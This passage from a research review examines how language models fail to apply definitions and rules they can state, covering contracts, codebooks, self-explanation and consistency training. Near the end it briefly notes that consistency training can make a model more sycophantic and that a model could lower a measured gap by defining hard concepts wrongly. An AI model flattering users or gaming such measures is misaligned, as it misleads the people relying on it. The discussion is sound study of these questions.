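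For each of 165 existing A1 and A2 questions, Kim and colleagues listed the rules and facts needed to answer it and how they relate, such as which is the principle and which is the exception. GPT-5.5 then wrote harder questions using only the listed rules and facts. After automated checks and human review, 287 questions remained, 78 at A2 and 209 at A3.

Eight models answered the questions in three conditions: with the question alone, with three of the listed facts added, and with further statements about how the facts relate. The researchers wrote these additions without looking at the question, so the additions could not hint at its answer.

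With the facts supplied, every model except Aya Expanse 32B scored 83.3–100% at A2. At A3, accuracy was 62.7–94.3%. Adding the application statements raised A3 accuracy by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points, or 6 to 32 more correct answers out of 209, so the model that scored 62.7% still missed at least 22% of the A3 questions with everything supplied.

The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol (released in autumn 2026), scored 92.3% at A3 with the question alone, so the facts can have added at most 2 points.

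Kim and colleagues interpret the gain from the application statements as evidence that models failed to apply knowledge they had. This is only partly right, because a statement that an exception overrides a rule is also knowledge, and a complete definition would often include it. The errors that remain after both additions are better evidence that models fail to apply what they know.

In a second analysis, GPT-5.4 read the reasoning behind the wrong answers that three Korean models gave without help. On 30 sets of matched questions, it attributed 37.3% of the errors at A1 to application, 60.0% at A2 and 76.9% at A3. At least two of the three models had got each starting question wrong, which may have made gaps in knowledge more common among the A1 errors. The new questions were also limited to ones that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be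 on typical questions.

### A contract's own definitions

Contracts often give a familiar word their own meaning, unlike KLEAR's rules, which mean the same thing everywhere. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give the example of a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered incorrectly when given only the clause and correctly when also given the definition.

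Wu and Xiao tested the model on 1,500 such questions, each with and without the contract's definition. They ran similar tests with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 761 questions about invented workplace vocabularies. In those tests they also tried a *prior gloss*, an explanation of the term that the model wrote without seeing the source.

| Questions | Text added | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Errors remaining | Right answers spoiled |
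|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The contract's definition | 78.7% → 84.0% | 163 | 157 | 83 |
| Invented vocabularies | The source's definition | 69.9% → 96.6% | 209 | 20 | 6 |
| Invented vocabularies | The model's prior gloss | 69.9% → 70.8% | 86 | 143 | 79 |

In the contracts, the definition corrected about half of the 320 initial errors but made 7% of the previously correct answers wrong, which is roughly one new error for every two fixed. Some of these changes may be noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question even when the prompt hasn't changed.

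Some of the remaining 157 errors have causes other than a failure to apply the definition. A definition may refer to another part of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. The answer keys are also unreliable, because a model wrote them. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13. Wrong keys are probably more common among the remaining errors than among all the questions, since a good definition can't help a model match a wrong key.

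The invented vocabularies are a cleaner test, because Wu and Xiao fixed the meanings in advance and both checkers supported 18 of 20 keys. On these vocabularies, the source definition removed over 90% of the errors. These two results suggest that a model can use a short, self-contained definition well, and that real documents are harder partly because their definitions are neither short nor self-contained.

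The prior gloss is the closest of these conditions to define-first prompting, and it gained only 7 correct answers out of 761. It changed 165 answers but spoiled almost as many as it fixed. We would expect this if the model already misunderstands the term, because writing down its definition only repeats the mistake. A gloss that a model wrote from the source scored 94.9%, nearly as well as the original wording, so the content of the definition mattered much more than who phrased it.

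In the same comparison on glossaries from Reddit communities, the source entry fixed 243 errors and spoiled 9 right answers. This seemingly larger effect deserves little weight because the checkers supported only 3 of 20 answer keys.

Models also gave little sign that they needed a definition. Of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 229 initial errors on the invented vocabularies, 93 recurred identically in all ten repeated attempts. On familiar words with new meanings, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. A system that looks up a definition only when the model seems unsure would therefore miss many of the errors. Systems that show a model only a few retrieved passages can also leave out the definition it needs. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests, only 29–44% of the passage sets contained the relevant definition.

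### Words that already mean something

A definition in the prompt may conflict with the meaning the model already learned for a word. In *WINODICT*, Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2022) studied this with sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. The researchers replaced "feared" with an invented word, "plested", and added the definition that to plest is to be scared of something or want to avoid it.

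To get a model's answer, Eisenschlos and colleagues replaced "they" with each candidate and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the rest of the sentence. They placed the definition either before the sentence, as anyone would in practice, or after it, where it was part of the text whose probability they measured. The table shows the accuracy of PaLM 540B, Google's largest model at the time, on sentences from the Winograd collection. Random guessing would score 50%.

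| Key word | No definition | Definition before | Definition after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 95.6% | 85.5% | 93.8% |
| Invented word | 52.0% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| Existing word with a new meaning | 51.1% | 66.1% | 75.6% |

The definition helped with invented words, but even with it in the better position, the model scored 17 points lower than on the original sentences. Existing words with new meanings were even harder. When the model did not need a definition because the word was the original one, adding a correct definition first lowered accuracy by 10 points.

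People also found the invented words harder. Ten volunteers scored 91.7% on these sentences, compared with 96.5% in an earlier study that used the original words. On the harder WinoGrande collection, the drop was larger, from 94.0% to 83.3%.

Since 2022, models have become much better at following prompts that redefine a word. Wu and Xiao tested newer models on 1,244 questions that explicitly give a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0% of the time.

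When the prompt doesn't define a word, models still fall back on its old meaning. On the invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 44.2% of questions incorrectly when they used a common word in a new sense, compared with 25.3% for invented words and 14.8% for words in their usual sense. With an unfamiliar word, a model can at least recognize that it doesn't know the meaning.

### Codebooks

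Social scientists define their categories in *codebooks*, manuals that tell annotators how to label texts. Two codebooks can define the same label differently. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) give the example of "protest", which in one project includes rallies in support of a person or policy and in another includes only gatherings against one. A model that labels texts by the ordinary sense of "protest" will mislabel some texts under one of these codebooks, however clear that codebook's definition is.

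Halterman and Keith tested small open models on codebooks for US protests, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. In one test, they added a strange exclusion to a category, saying it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the label only when both additions are present, so the other three combinations serve as controls. The two models tested did poorly on this test. They also did worse when the researchers replaced the label names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1, which removes the names' ordinary meaning but leaves the definitions intact.

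A model can fail to apply a definition in its prompt. Mistral 7B labelled a sentence in favour of more education funding "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)", even though the codebook's definition of the welfare label excludes education. On the Pakistan data, the model did better with only the label names than with a one-sentence definition of each.

Codebooks can still help. With the same model and dataset, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* that the full codebook, with its clarifications and examples, raised F1 from 0.449 to 0.548. F1 is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. The same comparison on the manifestos and the protest data changed F1 by only about 0.01, so a full codebook may help only where the label names are a poor guide.

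Mishra and colleagues also ran the clearest test of whether models follow the definitions. They reassigned every definition to a different label, so the entry for "riot" might define an assassination. Then they counted how often Mistral 7B gave the label the new codebook called for and how often it gave the original one. The last column shows the share of new labels that random guessing would get right.

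| Codebook | Labels | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave some other label | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 2.0% |

The model followed the new definitions about as often as chance would predict. On the protest data it mostly kept giving the original labels, which suggests it did not use the new definitions. On the Pakistan data it usually gave a label that matched neither the original nor the new definition. The new definitions evidently affected its answers there, because it gave the original label much more often with the normal codebook. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, followed the new definitions in 24.5% of the cases in the first two datasets and in none of the manifesto cases.

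This is a severe test, and a model that fails it is not always at fault. A human coder who found the definition of an assassination under "riot" might suspect a printing error and ignore it. The test also used open models from 2023 and 2024, much weaker than the systems that followed nearly every announced redefinition in Wu and Xiao's test. The results are therefore better evidence about cheap annotation tools than about frontier models.

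Fine-tuning on ordinary labelled examples raised F1 under the normal codebook. With the reassigned definitions, though, it made the models 4.6 to 29.4 points more likely to keep the original label and hardly changed how often they followed the new definition. A model can therefore become more accurate by learning how past annotators labelled texts, without getting better at following the written rules.

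*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain from fuller definitions and a reason to doubt it. The task is to label what one political actor does to another, and the distinctions are fine. Announcing a hunger strike is labelled THREATEN, staging it PROTEST, and ending it after negotiations YIELD. Averaged over four small open models, F1 on the 15 labels rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 with examples and rules for borderline cases.

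But when He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the best codebook, 21.2% of the answers changed, although the definitions stayed the same. If the model had been applying the definitions, their order would not have affected its answers. Adding an instruction to reason step by step did not help either.

An older system scored 0.824 on the same task. Researchers had turned the codebook into short hypotheses, such as whether an action had already happened. A language model only had to judge each hypothesis, and a hand-built decision tree applied the rules to combine the results. The systems differ in several ways, but the comparison suggests that putting the right rules in the prompt gives only part of the benefit they can provide.

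Comparing a model's labels with human labels can also fail to reveal that a codebook is incomplete. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), also by Halterman and Keith, simulates human coders and a model using a definition of protest that doesn't exclude violent events. Both count violent events as protests, so their labels agree even though the definition is wrong.

### Class definitions and requested explanations

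Many annotation projects give a model only a line or two about each class. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, tested how much this helps. They varied four features of the prompt, including whether it defined the classes and whether it asked for an explanation, across four tasks and three models. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave these results:

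| Task | Accuracy without → with definitions | Accuracy without → with a requested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 69.5% → 73.1% | 71.3% → 71.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Not tested | 46.1% → 36.2% |
| Stance towards a rumour | 61.8% → 61.5% | 59.6% → 63.7% |
| Framing of gun-violence news | 53.2% → 67.8% | 67.0% → 54.9% |

Definitions helped most with news framing, where a research team created the classes and their names are hard to understand without explanation. The benefit did not carry over reliably to other models. Definitions lowered PaLM 2's accuracy on toxic comments slightly and Falcon 7B's by 7 points. PaLM 2 seemed to gain 14 points on news framing, but it gave a usable answer less than 1% of the time with definitions in the prompt, so that gain is almost meaningless.

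Asking ChatGPT for an explanation changed its answers. It labelled 19.7% of the film reviews neutral without the request and 54.4% with it, while human annotators had labelled about 18% neutral. The cause may have been the request rather than the explanation. To read the labels, the researchers discarded everything after the word "explanation", which suggests that the label often came first. In those responses, the model chose its label before writing the explanation, so only the request could have affected the label.

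Results since then are mixed. Mohammadi and colleagues compared prompts with and without expert definitions, scoring accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On a standard task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, definitions made all four models worse, and GPT-4 fell from 0.86 to 0.80. On hate speech, definitions improved all four, and GPT-4 rose from 0.33 to 0.36. On posts about mental health, two models improved, one stayed the same and one got much worse. A plausible reason for the drop on the sentence task is that the models had met it many times in training, so a definition could only interfere, as it did with the original words in WinoDict.

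Better explanations did not always come with better answers. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 definitions and worked examples for hate speech, the overlap between its explanations and those of human annotators rose from 0.05 to 0.31, but its classification score fell from 0.33 to 0.30. The overlap measure counts shared wording, so GPT-4 may just have copied the style of the examples.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), the largest recent study of this question, tested nine models on datasets of toxic language. Better prompts, with definitions, examples or automatic tuning, corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models had made when given just the name of the task. The questions were yes/no, so random guessing would have corrected half of the errors, though it would also have made half of the right answers wrong. The models tended to keep their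 first answers, particularly those they had given with high confidence. Some of the answers counted as errors may have been right, since people often disagree about what is toxic.

Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. This link is weak, accounting for about 17% of the remaining variation, and some of it may arise because better models both explain and label well.

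The models did respond to definitions, however. When the researchers gave them the definition of a related but different concept, such as hate speech in place of general toxicity, the labels shifted in a consistent direction. The models' reported confidence did not drop, so a user who pasted in the wrong definition would get no warning. The models seem to move part of the way towards a plausible definition and mostly ignore one that contradicts the label's name.

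### Rules or the examples beside them

Codebooks and textbooks usually explain a rule and then illustrate it, so a gain from adding the text could come from either the explanation or the examples. Mishra and colleagues tested the two separately, using as examples retrieved labelled texts similar to the one being labelled. On the Pakistan data, Mistral 7B's F1 was 0.548 with the codebook alone, 0.774 with the codebook and the examples, and 0.778 with the examples alone.

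Choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples, without using a language model, recovered 93% of that gain on the Pakistan data and 75% on the manifestos. When the researchers reassigned the definitions and relabelled the examples to match, the models did much better on the new scheme than when the examples kept their old labels. Far more of the rule's effect came from the examples than from its wording.

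Translation is a purer case of this question. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues reported that models could learn to translate Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the internet, from a single grammar book in the prompt. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, split the book into its translated example sentences and its grammatical explanations, then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by overlap with a reference translation.

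| Material in the prompt | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translation into English, although they make up less than a fifth of it. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each. They also found that the scores correlated closely with how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the prompt. This probably explains why the explanations did better than no material, since the text of a grammar book mentions many words of the language.

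The relevant rule may be hard to find in a whole grammar book, so *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested translation from Manchu with only the grammar excerpts that matched the features of each sentence. The excerpts helped with some sentences but added little overall when the prompt already had a dictionary and example translations.

Translation may also be the wrong test for a grammar book, because a model that doesn't know a verb can't make use of how it inflects. Aycock and colleagues therefore tried two tasks that depend more on grammar: picking the real sentence over a scrambled copy, and labelling the parts of each word. They replaced the book's explanations with a list of the language's general features, such as its word order, and kept the examples. This combination narrowly did best on both tasks, beating the examples alone by up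 to 3 points at spotting scrambled sentences and by 0.7 points (46.1% to 45.4%) at labelling word parts. The labelling test had only 97 sentences, so the smaller difference could easily be chance. The book's explanations alone scored 21.0% on that test.

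## Self-explanation of examples and rules

In self-explanation, a model explains a worked example, a problem or a rule and then uses the explanation in later answers. Self-explanation starts from cases, whereas define-first prompting starts from the name of a concept. Given an example x₁ with its answer y₁, the model writes an explanation e of how to get from x₁ to y₁. It then answers a new question x with the example and explanation in its context, giving answer a with probability p(a | x₁, e, y₁, x). The model can also write down the rule that several examples seem to share and apply it to x.

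The method therefore works even when nobody has named or defined the concept. But it can fail in a new way, because an explanation that fits all the examples can still be wrong about the next case.

### The self-explanation effect in people

The term "self-explanation" comes from research on how students learn physics. *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989) described eight students who talked aloud as they studied three worked examples on Newton's laws. Such examples often give the steps without the reasons. One shows a block hanging from three strings and treats the knot as "the body" without explaining why. Students have to work out for themselves that the knot is at rest, so the forces on it must add up to zero.

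The four students who later solved more problems (82% correct on average) had given 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for the other four (46% correct). The study had eight students and did not tell them how much to explain, so this could simply mean that stronger students explain more.

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) prompted 14 students aged 13 and 14 to explain each of 101 sentences about the circulatory system, while ten others read the passage twice. The prompted group's scores rose by 32 percentage points from pretest to posttest, and the other group's by 22.

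The prompted students took 2 hours 5 minutes on average and the others 1 hour 6 minutes, although the second reading was supposed to make the study times roughly equal. At 22 points the experimenter also asked the prompted students what a part such as the atrium was for, which may have helped them with the harder test questions.

Many later experiments found a benefit too. In 2018, Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons in a meta-analysis and found that prompting people to self-explain raised their results by an average of 0.55 standard deviations (g = 0.55). At that size, the average prompted learner would do better than about 71% of unprompted ones. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a research summary for teachers, lists the effects by task as 0.79 for studying a text, 0.48 for solving problems and 0.36 for studying worked examples. The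 effect was smallest for worked examples, which are the closest match to what language models get in the methods described below.

The main objection to self-explanation is that it takes time. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains immediately after the lesson but much less evidence of gains in classrooms or after a delay. In two earlier experiments, the advantage of self-explanation disappeared when the control group spent the same total time practising more problems.

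In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this objection by giving 92 adults exactly an hour of calculus practice. One group only solved problems. Another also picked an explanation from a menu after each problem, and a third wrote an explanation and got feedback on it from a language model.

| Group | Problems completed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
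| No explanation | 58.9 | 75.2% | 84.6% |
| Explanation from a menu | 43.8 | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| Written explanation with feedback | 16.9 | 76.0% | 85.2% |

The people who wrote explanations learned about as much as the control group from less than a third as many problems. That suggests explaining was worth the time it took, but not that it was better than practice.

The only significant difference was on unfamiliar problems that did not give enough information to answer. On these, the people who had written explanations scored 11.9 points higher than the control group on explaining their reasoning. They also chose the right answer more often, by 9.3 points, but that difference could easily be chance. A language model had graded their explanations during practice with the same four-level scoring scheme as on the test, so they may have learned what earned high scores. The evidence that practice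 improved their explanations is stronger than the evidence that it improved their answers, and this method is supposed to close the same gap between explaining and answering in models.

In preliminary results from LearnLab's *Hausmann Study*, explanations that students wrote themselves helped them more than ready-made ones did. Wu and Xiao report the closest result for models. In their tests with invented vocabularies, by contrast, the content of a definition mattered much more than who had phrased it.

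### When explaining leads people to overgeneralise

Explaining can also make learning worse. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had 240 people sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". After each guess, participants saw the right answer and then either explained it or said aloud whatever they were thinking.

Daxes suited cold climates and Kezzes warm ones. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so participants could sort all ten by memorising their colours. The climate pattern always held for half of the participants. For the rest, two vehicles broke it in every round, and these two changed from round to round, so only the colours were reliable.

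When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained failed to sort all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned the climate features better and the colours worse. When the pattern always held, the explainers were slightly faster, though not significantly. In a second experiment, about which people donate to charity, explaining similarly increased errors when the patterns had exceptions and made no difference when they did not.

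Williams and Lombrozo, in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, proposed that explaining makes learners look for a pattern that unifies what they see. This helps when the pattern always holds but hurts when it has exceptions. Li, Krishnan and Padman found a similar problem, though perhaps with a different cause: models asked to list preconditions then saw too many requirements. Asking for explanations also lowered accuracy in some annotation tasks. A fair test of self-explanation therefore needs cases that break the pattern as well as cases that fit it.

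### Self-Explain

Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, adapted the idea to language models in a method called Self-Explain. People often put solved examples in a prompt, each with reasoning written by an expert. Self-Explain replaces the expert's reasoning with the model's own:

1. Take five questions with known answers.
2. Show the model each question with its answer and ask it to explain how to reach that answer.
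3. Show the model the question and its explanation without the answer. If it does not arrive at the answer, discard the explanation.
4. Put the questions, explanations and answers in the prompt, followed by a new question.
5. Have the model write an explanation for the new question and then answer it.

In a variant, the model explains each example in five different ways, and the prompt includes one at random. Zhao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require everyday knowledge.

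| Prompt | MedMCQA | MedQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples without reasoning | 51.7% | 52.1% | 46.8% |
| "Think step by step", no examples | 51.1% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Examples with human-written reasoning | 53.1% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Self-Explain | 53.2% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| Self-Explain, five explanations each | 56.6% | 59.6% | 59.7% |
| The same, but explaining wrong answers | 56.0% | 59.4% | 59.1% |

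Self-Explain beat the human-written reasoning by about 2 points on two of the datasets and matched it on the third. With five explanations per example, it led by about 4 points on all three. These gains are useful because expert explanations are expensive, but they are small, and guessing would score about 50% on StrategyQA.

For the last row, Zhao and colleagues had the model explain random wrong answers instead, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. If the explanations worked by teaching the model how to reason about medicine, explanations of wrong answers should have been much less useful. The filter in step 3 would not remove these explanations, since it only checks that an explanation leads the model to the answer it was given.

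Zhao and colleagues think that the wording of an explanation matters more than its correctness, and that a model reasons best from examples phrased like its training text. Four of the five models they tested did best with their own explanations. Explanations from GPT-3.5 lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Llama 2 7B from 28.4% to 18.1%, while its own explanations raised it to 30.6%.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes Self-Explain quite different from what the physics students did. The students worked out the reasons behind the steps, while the model may get little more than samples of its own style.

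### Analogical prompting

In analogical prompting, the model also writes the examples. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the model a problem and, in the same prompt, ask it to recall three relevant but different problems, explain their solutions, and then solve the original problem.

In one example, an airline hands out three steak and three fish meals at random to a crew of six, and the question is how likely both pilots are to get fish. GPT-3.5 first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container. It then used the same method to get the answer, 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

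Yasunaga and colleagues report an average gain of 4 points over other prompts across mathematics, programming and logic tasks. With smaller models, retrieving real examples worked better than having the model generate them, which makes sense because the method doesn't check whether the generated solutions are right.

On programming problems, the models sometimes relied too much on the details of their examples. Yasunaga and colleagues fixed this by also asking the models to write a short tutorial on the core concepts. The tutorial worked better before the examples than after them, because the model then chose examples that could be solved the same way as the problem, not just ones with similar wording. This version is close to define-first prompting, with the examples showing how to use the definition.

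These results come from 2023, when models needed a prompt to reason at length. Many current models do so without one, and examples no longer always help them. Jang, Park and colleagues found in 2026 that ten correct examples led GPT-5.2 to fit a pattern when it could have derived the answer from a formula. Those examples contained no explanations. Explained examples might do less harm, but they did not test this.

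### Stating a rule but failing to apply it

If a model draws a rule from examples, researchers can test separately whether the rule is right and whether the model can use it. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) does this with GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle. The model must work out which objects set off a machine (ACRE), how to translate made-up words into sequences of colours (MiniSCAN), what rule turns one list of numbers into another (List Functions), and what rule changes one small grid of colours into another (MiniARC).

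Their method uses an *interpreter*, an ordinary program that applies a rule exactly as written. GPT-4 looks at the examples and proposes five rules. The interpreter applies each rule h to each example and gives it a score:

score(h) = examples where the rule gives the right output / all examples shown

GPT-4 is given the best rule and a list of the examples that rule fails on, and it revises the rule, for up to three rounds. The interpreter then applies the final rule to new cases. The table compares this method with asking GPT-4 for the answers directly. A puzzle counts as fully solved only if every new case is right.

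| Puzzle | New cases right: direct | New cases right: rule and interpreter | Fully solved: direct | Fully solved: rule and interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0% | 82.5% | 28.0% | 59.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| List Functions | 65.1% | 71.2% | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| MiniARC | 33.1% | 18.7% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 got most of the individual cases right when asked directly but never solved a whole puzzle, so it was not following one rule consistently. With the interpreter, it solved 85% of the puzzles.

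Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4 apply the same finished rules in place of the interpreter. Performance fell on all four kinds of puzzle, and on MiniSCAN the share of fully solved puzzles dropped from over 80% to almost zero. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a majority vote over several answers closed the gap.

GPT-4 could therefore write a correct rule, have it in its context, and still misapply it. But MiniSCAN's rules are a small grammar that has to be applied repeatedly, so a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Offering "soft" as a rhyme for "out" is a different failure, because applying that rule takes only one step. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model shouldn't be expected to match a program at applying rules. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the gap they measured is probably out of date.

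The interpreter applies each rule without error, so the answer depends entirely on the rule. It also tests each rule against the examples before anyone relies on it, which GPT-4 could not do well for itself. When GPT-4 both applied and tested the rules, it solved none of the MiniSCAN puzzles.

An interpreter doesn't help if the rule is bad, though. On MiniARC, GPT-4's rules were often long and hard to follow, and it got more cases right by answering directly. When a rule failed and GPT-4 needed a new idea, it also tended to add exceptions to the old rule. After "remove the value 2" failed, it proposed removing 6 if the list contained one and 2 otherwise. The people who sorted Daxes and Kezzes made the opposite mistake and kept the pattern despite its exceptions.

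The approach also needs rules that a program can run. For List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 translated its rule from English into Python, and models that write and run their own code can now do this routinely. But no program can decide whether a Reddit post shows the sunk cost fallacy. For that kind of task, software can at most combine a model's smaller judgements, as the decision tree for labelling political events did.

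### Applying a rule without being able to state it

Models can also fail the other way round. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave models strings of five words labelled true or false according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models had to label new strings, then state the rule.

With 64 labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3. Each figure covers only the three types of rule on which that model had labelled strings most accurately.

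The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to label strings. On ten types of rule, it was at least 90% accurate on both ordinary strings and altered ones, such as a string with a misspelt keyword. But when they asked it to state the rules, it got none of 200 right. It often failed to choose the correct rule even from two options. Fine-tuning on correct explanations made it better at choosing but barely improved the rules it stated in its own words.

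When the researchers left changes to the text's formatting out of the training and then tested the model on them, its accuracy stayed above 90% on only three of the ten rules. The model may therefore have learned something close to each rule but not the rule itself. That would make its failure less strange, because the expected explanation would not have described its behaviour accurately. Sherburn and colleagues also acknowledge that the GPT-3 models, unlike GPT-4, had no general training in following instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

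Together with Qiu and colleagues' results, this means that neither ability guarantees the other.

### Writing down what experts do

Human experts, too, have *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how they use but struggle to put into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could write down this knowledge by studying what experts do, and whether the resulting text would improve later answers.

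The study used online maths lessons in which a child makes a mistake, with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply to each mistake. GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations and listed the steps that the experts seemed to follow, such as beginning by acknowledging the student's effort. It then replied to mistakes in 122 new conversations, with different kinds of guidance in its prompt. GPT-4o also graded every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human it sounded. The table shows the average gain over replies written with no guidance.

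| Guidance in the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|
| Three steps that researchers drew from interviews with four expert tutors | +0.47 |
| Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | +0.43 |
| Steps that GPT-4o wrote from the conversations, limited to three | +0.62 |
| Steps that GPT-4o wrote from the conversations, with no limit | +0.72 |

When their number was not limited, the steps from the conversations scored 0.25 points higher than the experts' own account, a small but statistically significant difference. The steps that GPT-4o wrote without reading the conversations did no better than the interviews. Guidance based on only one to three conversations gave lower and less stable scores.

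As a control, Cho and colleagues replaced the guidance with general tutoring tips from two university websites. Overall scores did not differ significantly from those with the best guidance. The general tips produced replies that sounded at least as caring, but the guidance from the conversations produced more useful ones, by 0.40 and 0.60 points. Tips on teaching writing did worse overall, even after the researchers replaced the writing terms with mathematical ones. The content of the guidance therefore mattered, but general tutoring tips produced much of the overall gain.

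The grades should be treated with some caution. The experts' real replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's unguided ones, so either their replies were barely better or the grades didn't reflect how much better they were. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies. Their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a rank correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54), the measure that matters most for learning. Nobody measured whether the children learned more.

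The guidance also helped people. In a second experiment, 456 novices wrote replies after training with one kind of guidance or none. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts, and those given the interview-based steps scored 0.43 below. Those given the steps from the conversations scored about the same as the experts, and most of their advantage over the interview-based group came from sounding more caring.

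The main results held when Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the whole task, but not with the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku. Its own guidance did not improve its replies, and the three-step version made them worse. The method may therefore help weaker models least.

The main comparison also has no condition in which the model answers with the expert conversations in its prompt and no written steps. In the codebook and translation studies, most of the improvement came from the examples, and written rules added little. The same could be true here, so the experiment shows that written steps can carry over some of what the experts do, but not that they work better than showing the model the conversations directly.

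## Training explanations and answers to agree

The methods covered so far mostly add text to the prompt. Consistency training instead changes the model's weights. It rewards the model when its explanation agrees with its behaviour, which it produces separately.

The simplest version uses two prompts. The first, q, asks for an explanation e, such as a definition of slant rhyme or a description of how the model handles some kind of request. The second, x, gives the model a task, such as judging a pair of words, and its response y is its behaviour. The model writes e and y without seeing the other. A consistency score φ(e, y) is high when the explanation predicts the behaviour and low when it doesn't. *Explanation–behaviour consistency* is the average score over many pairs of explanations and responses.

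### Two ways to reach agreement

Suppose a model defines slant rhyme correctly but accepts "time" and "lime", which rhyme perfectly, as an example. Training its explanations and answers to agree could teach it to reject the pair, or it could change its definition to any two words that rhyme. With the second change, the model would still misjudge the pair and its definition would be wrong too. Training makes a model apply its explanation better only if it changes the model's behaviour.

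Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call training that changes behaviour *self-alignment* and training that changes explanations *self-description*. Self-description is useful because people can work around a fault that a model reports accurately. But it can make measures of the gap look better than they should. The potemkin rate covers only concepts that a model has defined correctly, so a model could lower its rate by getting the definitions of difficult concepts wrong. The explanation–application gap would shrink as well. Researchers therefore need to report how often explanations are right, as well as how often they match behaviour.

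A model's explanation and answer can agree and both be wrong. Pres and colleagues note that consistency training can make a model more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with its user) if researchers have already trained that tendency into it.

### Forerunners

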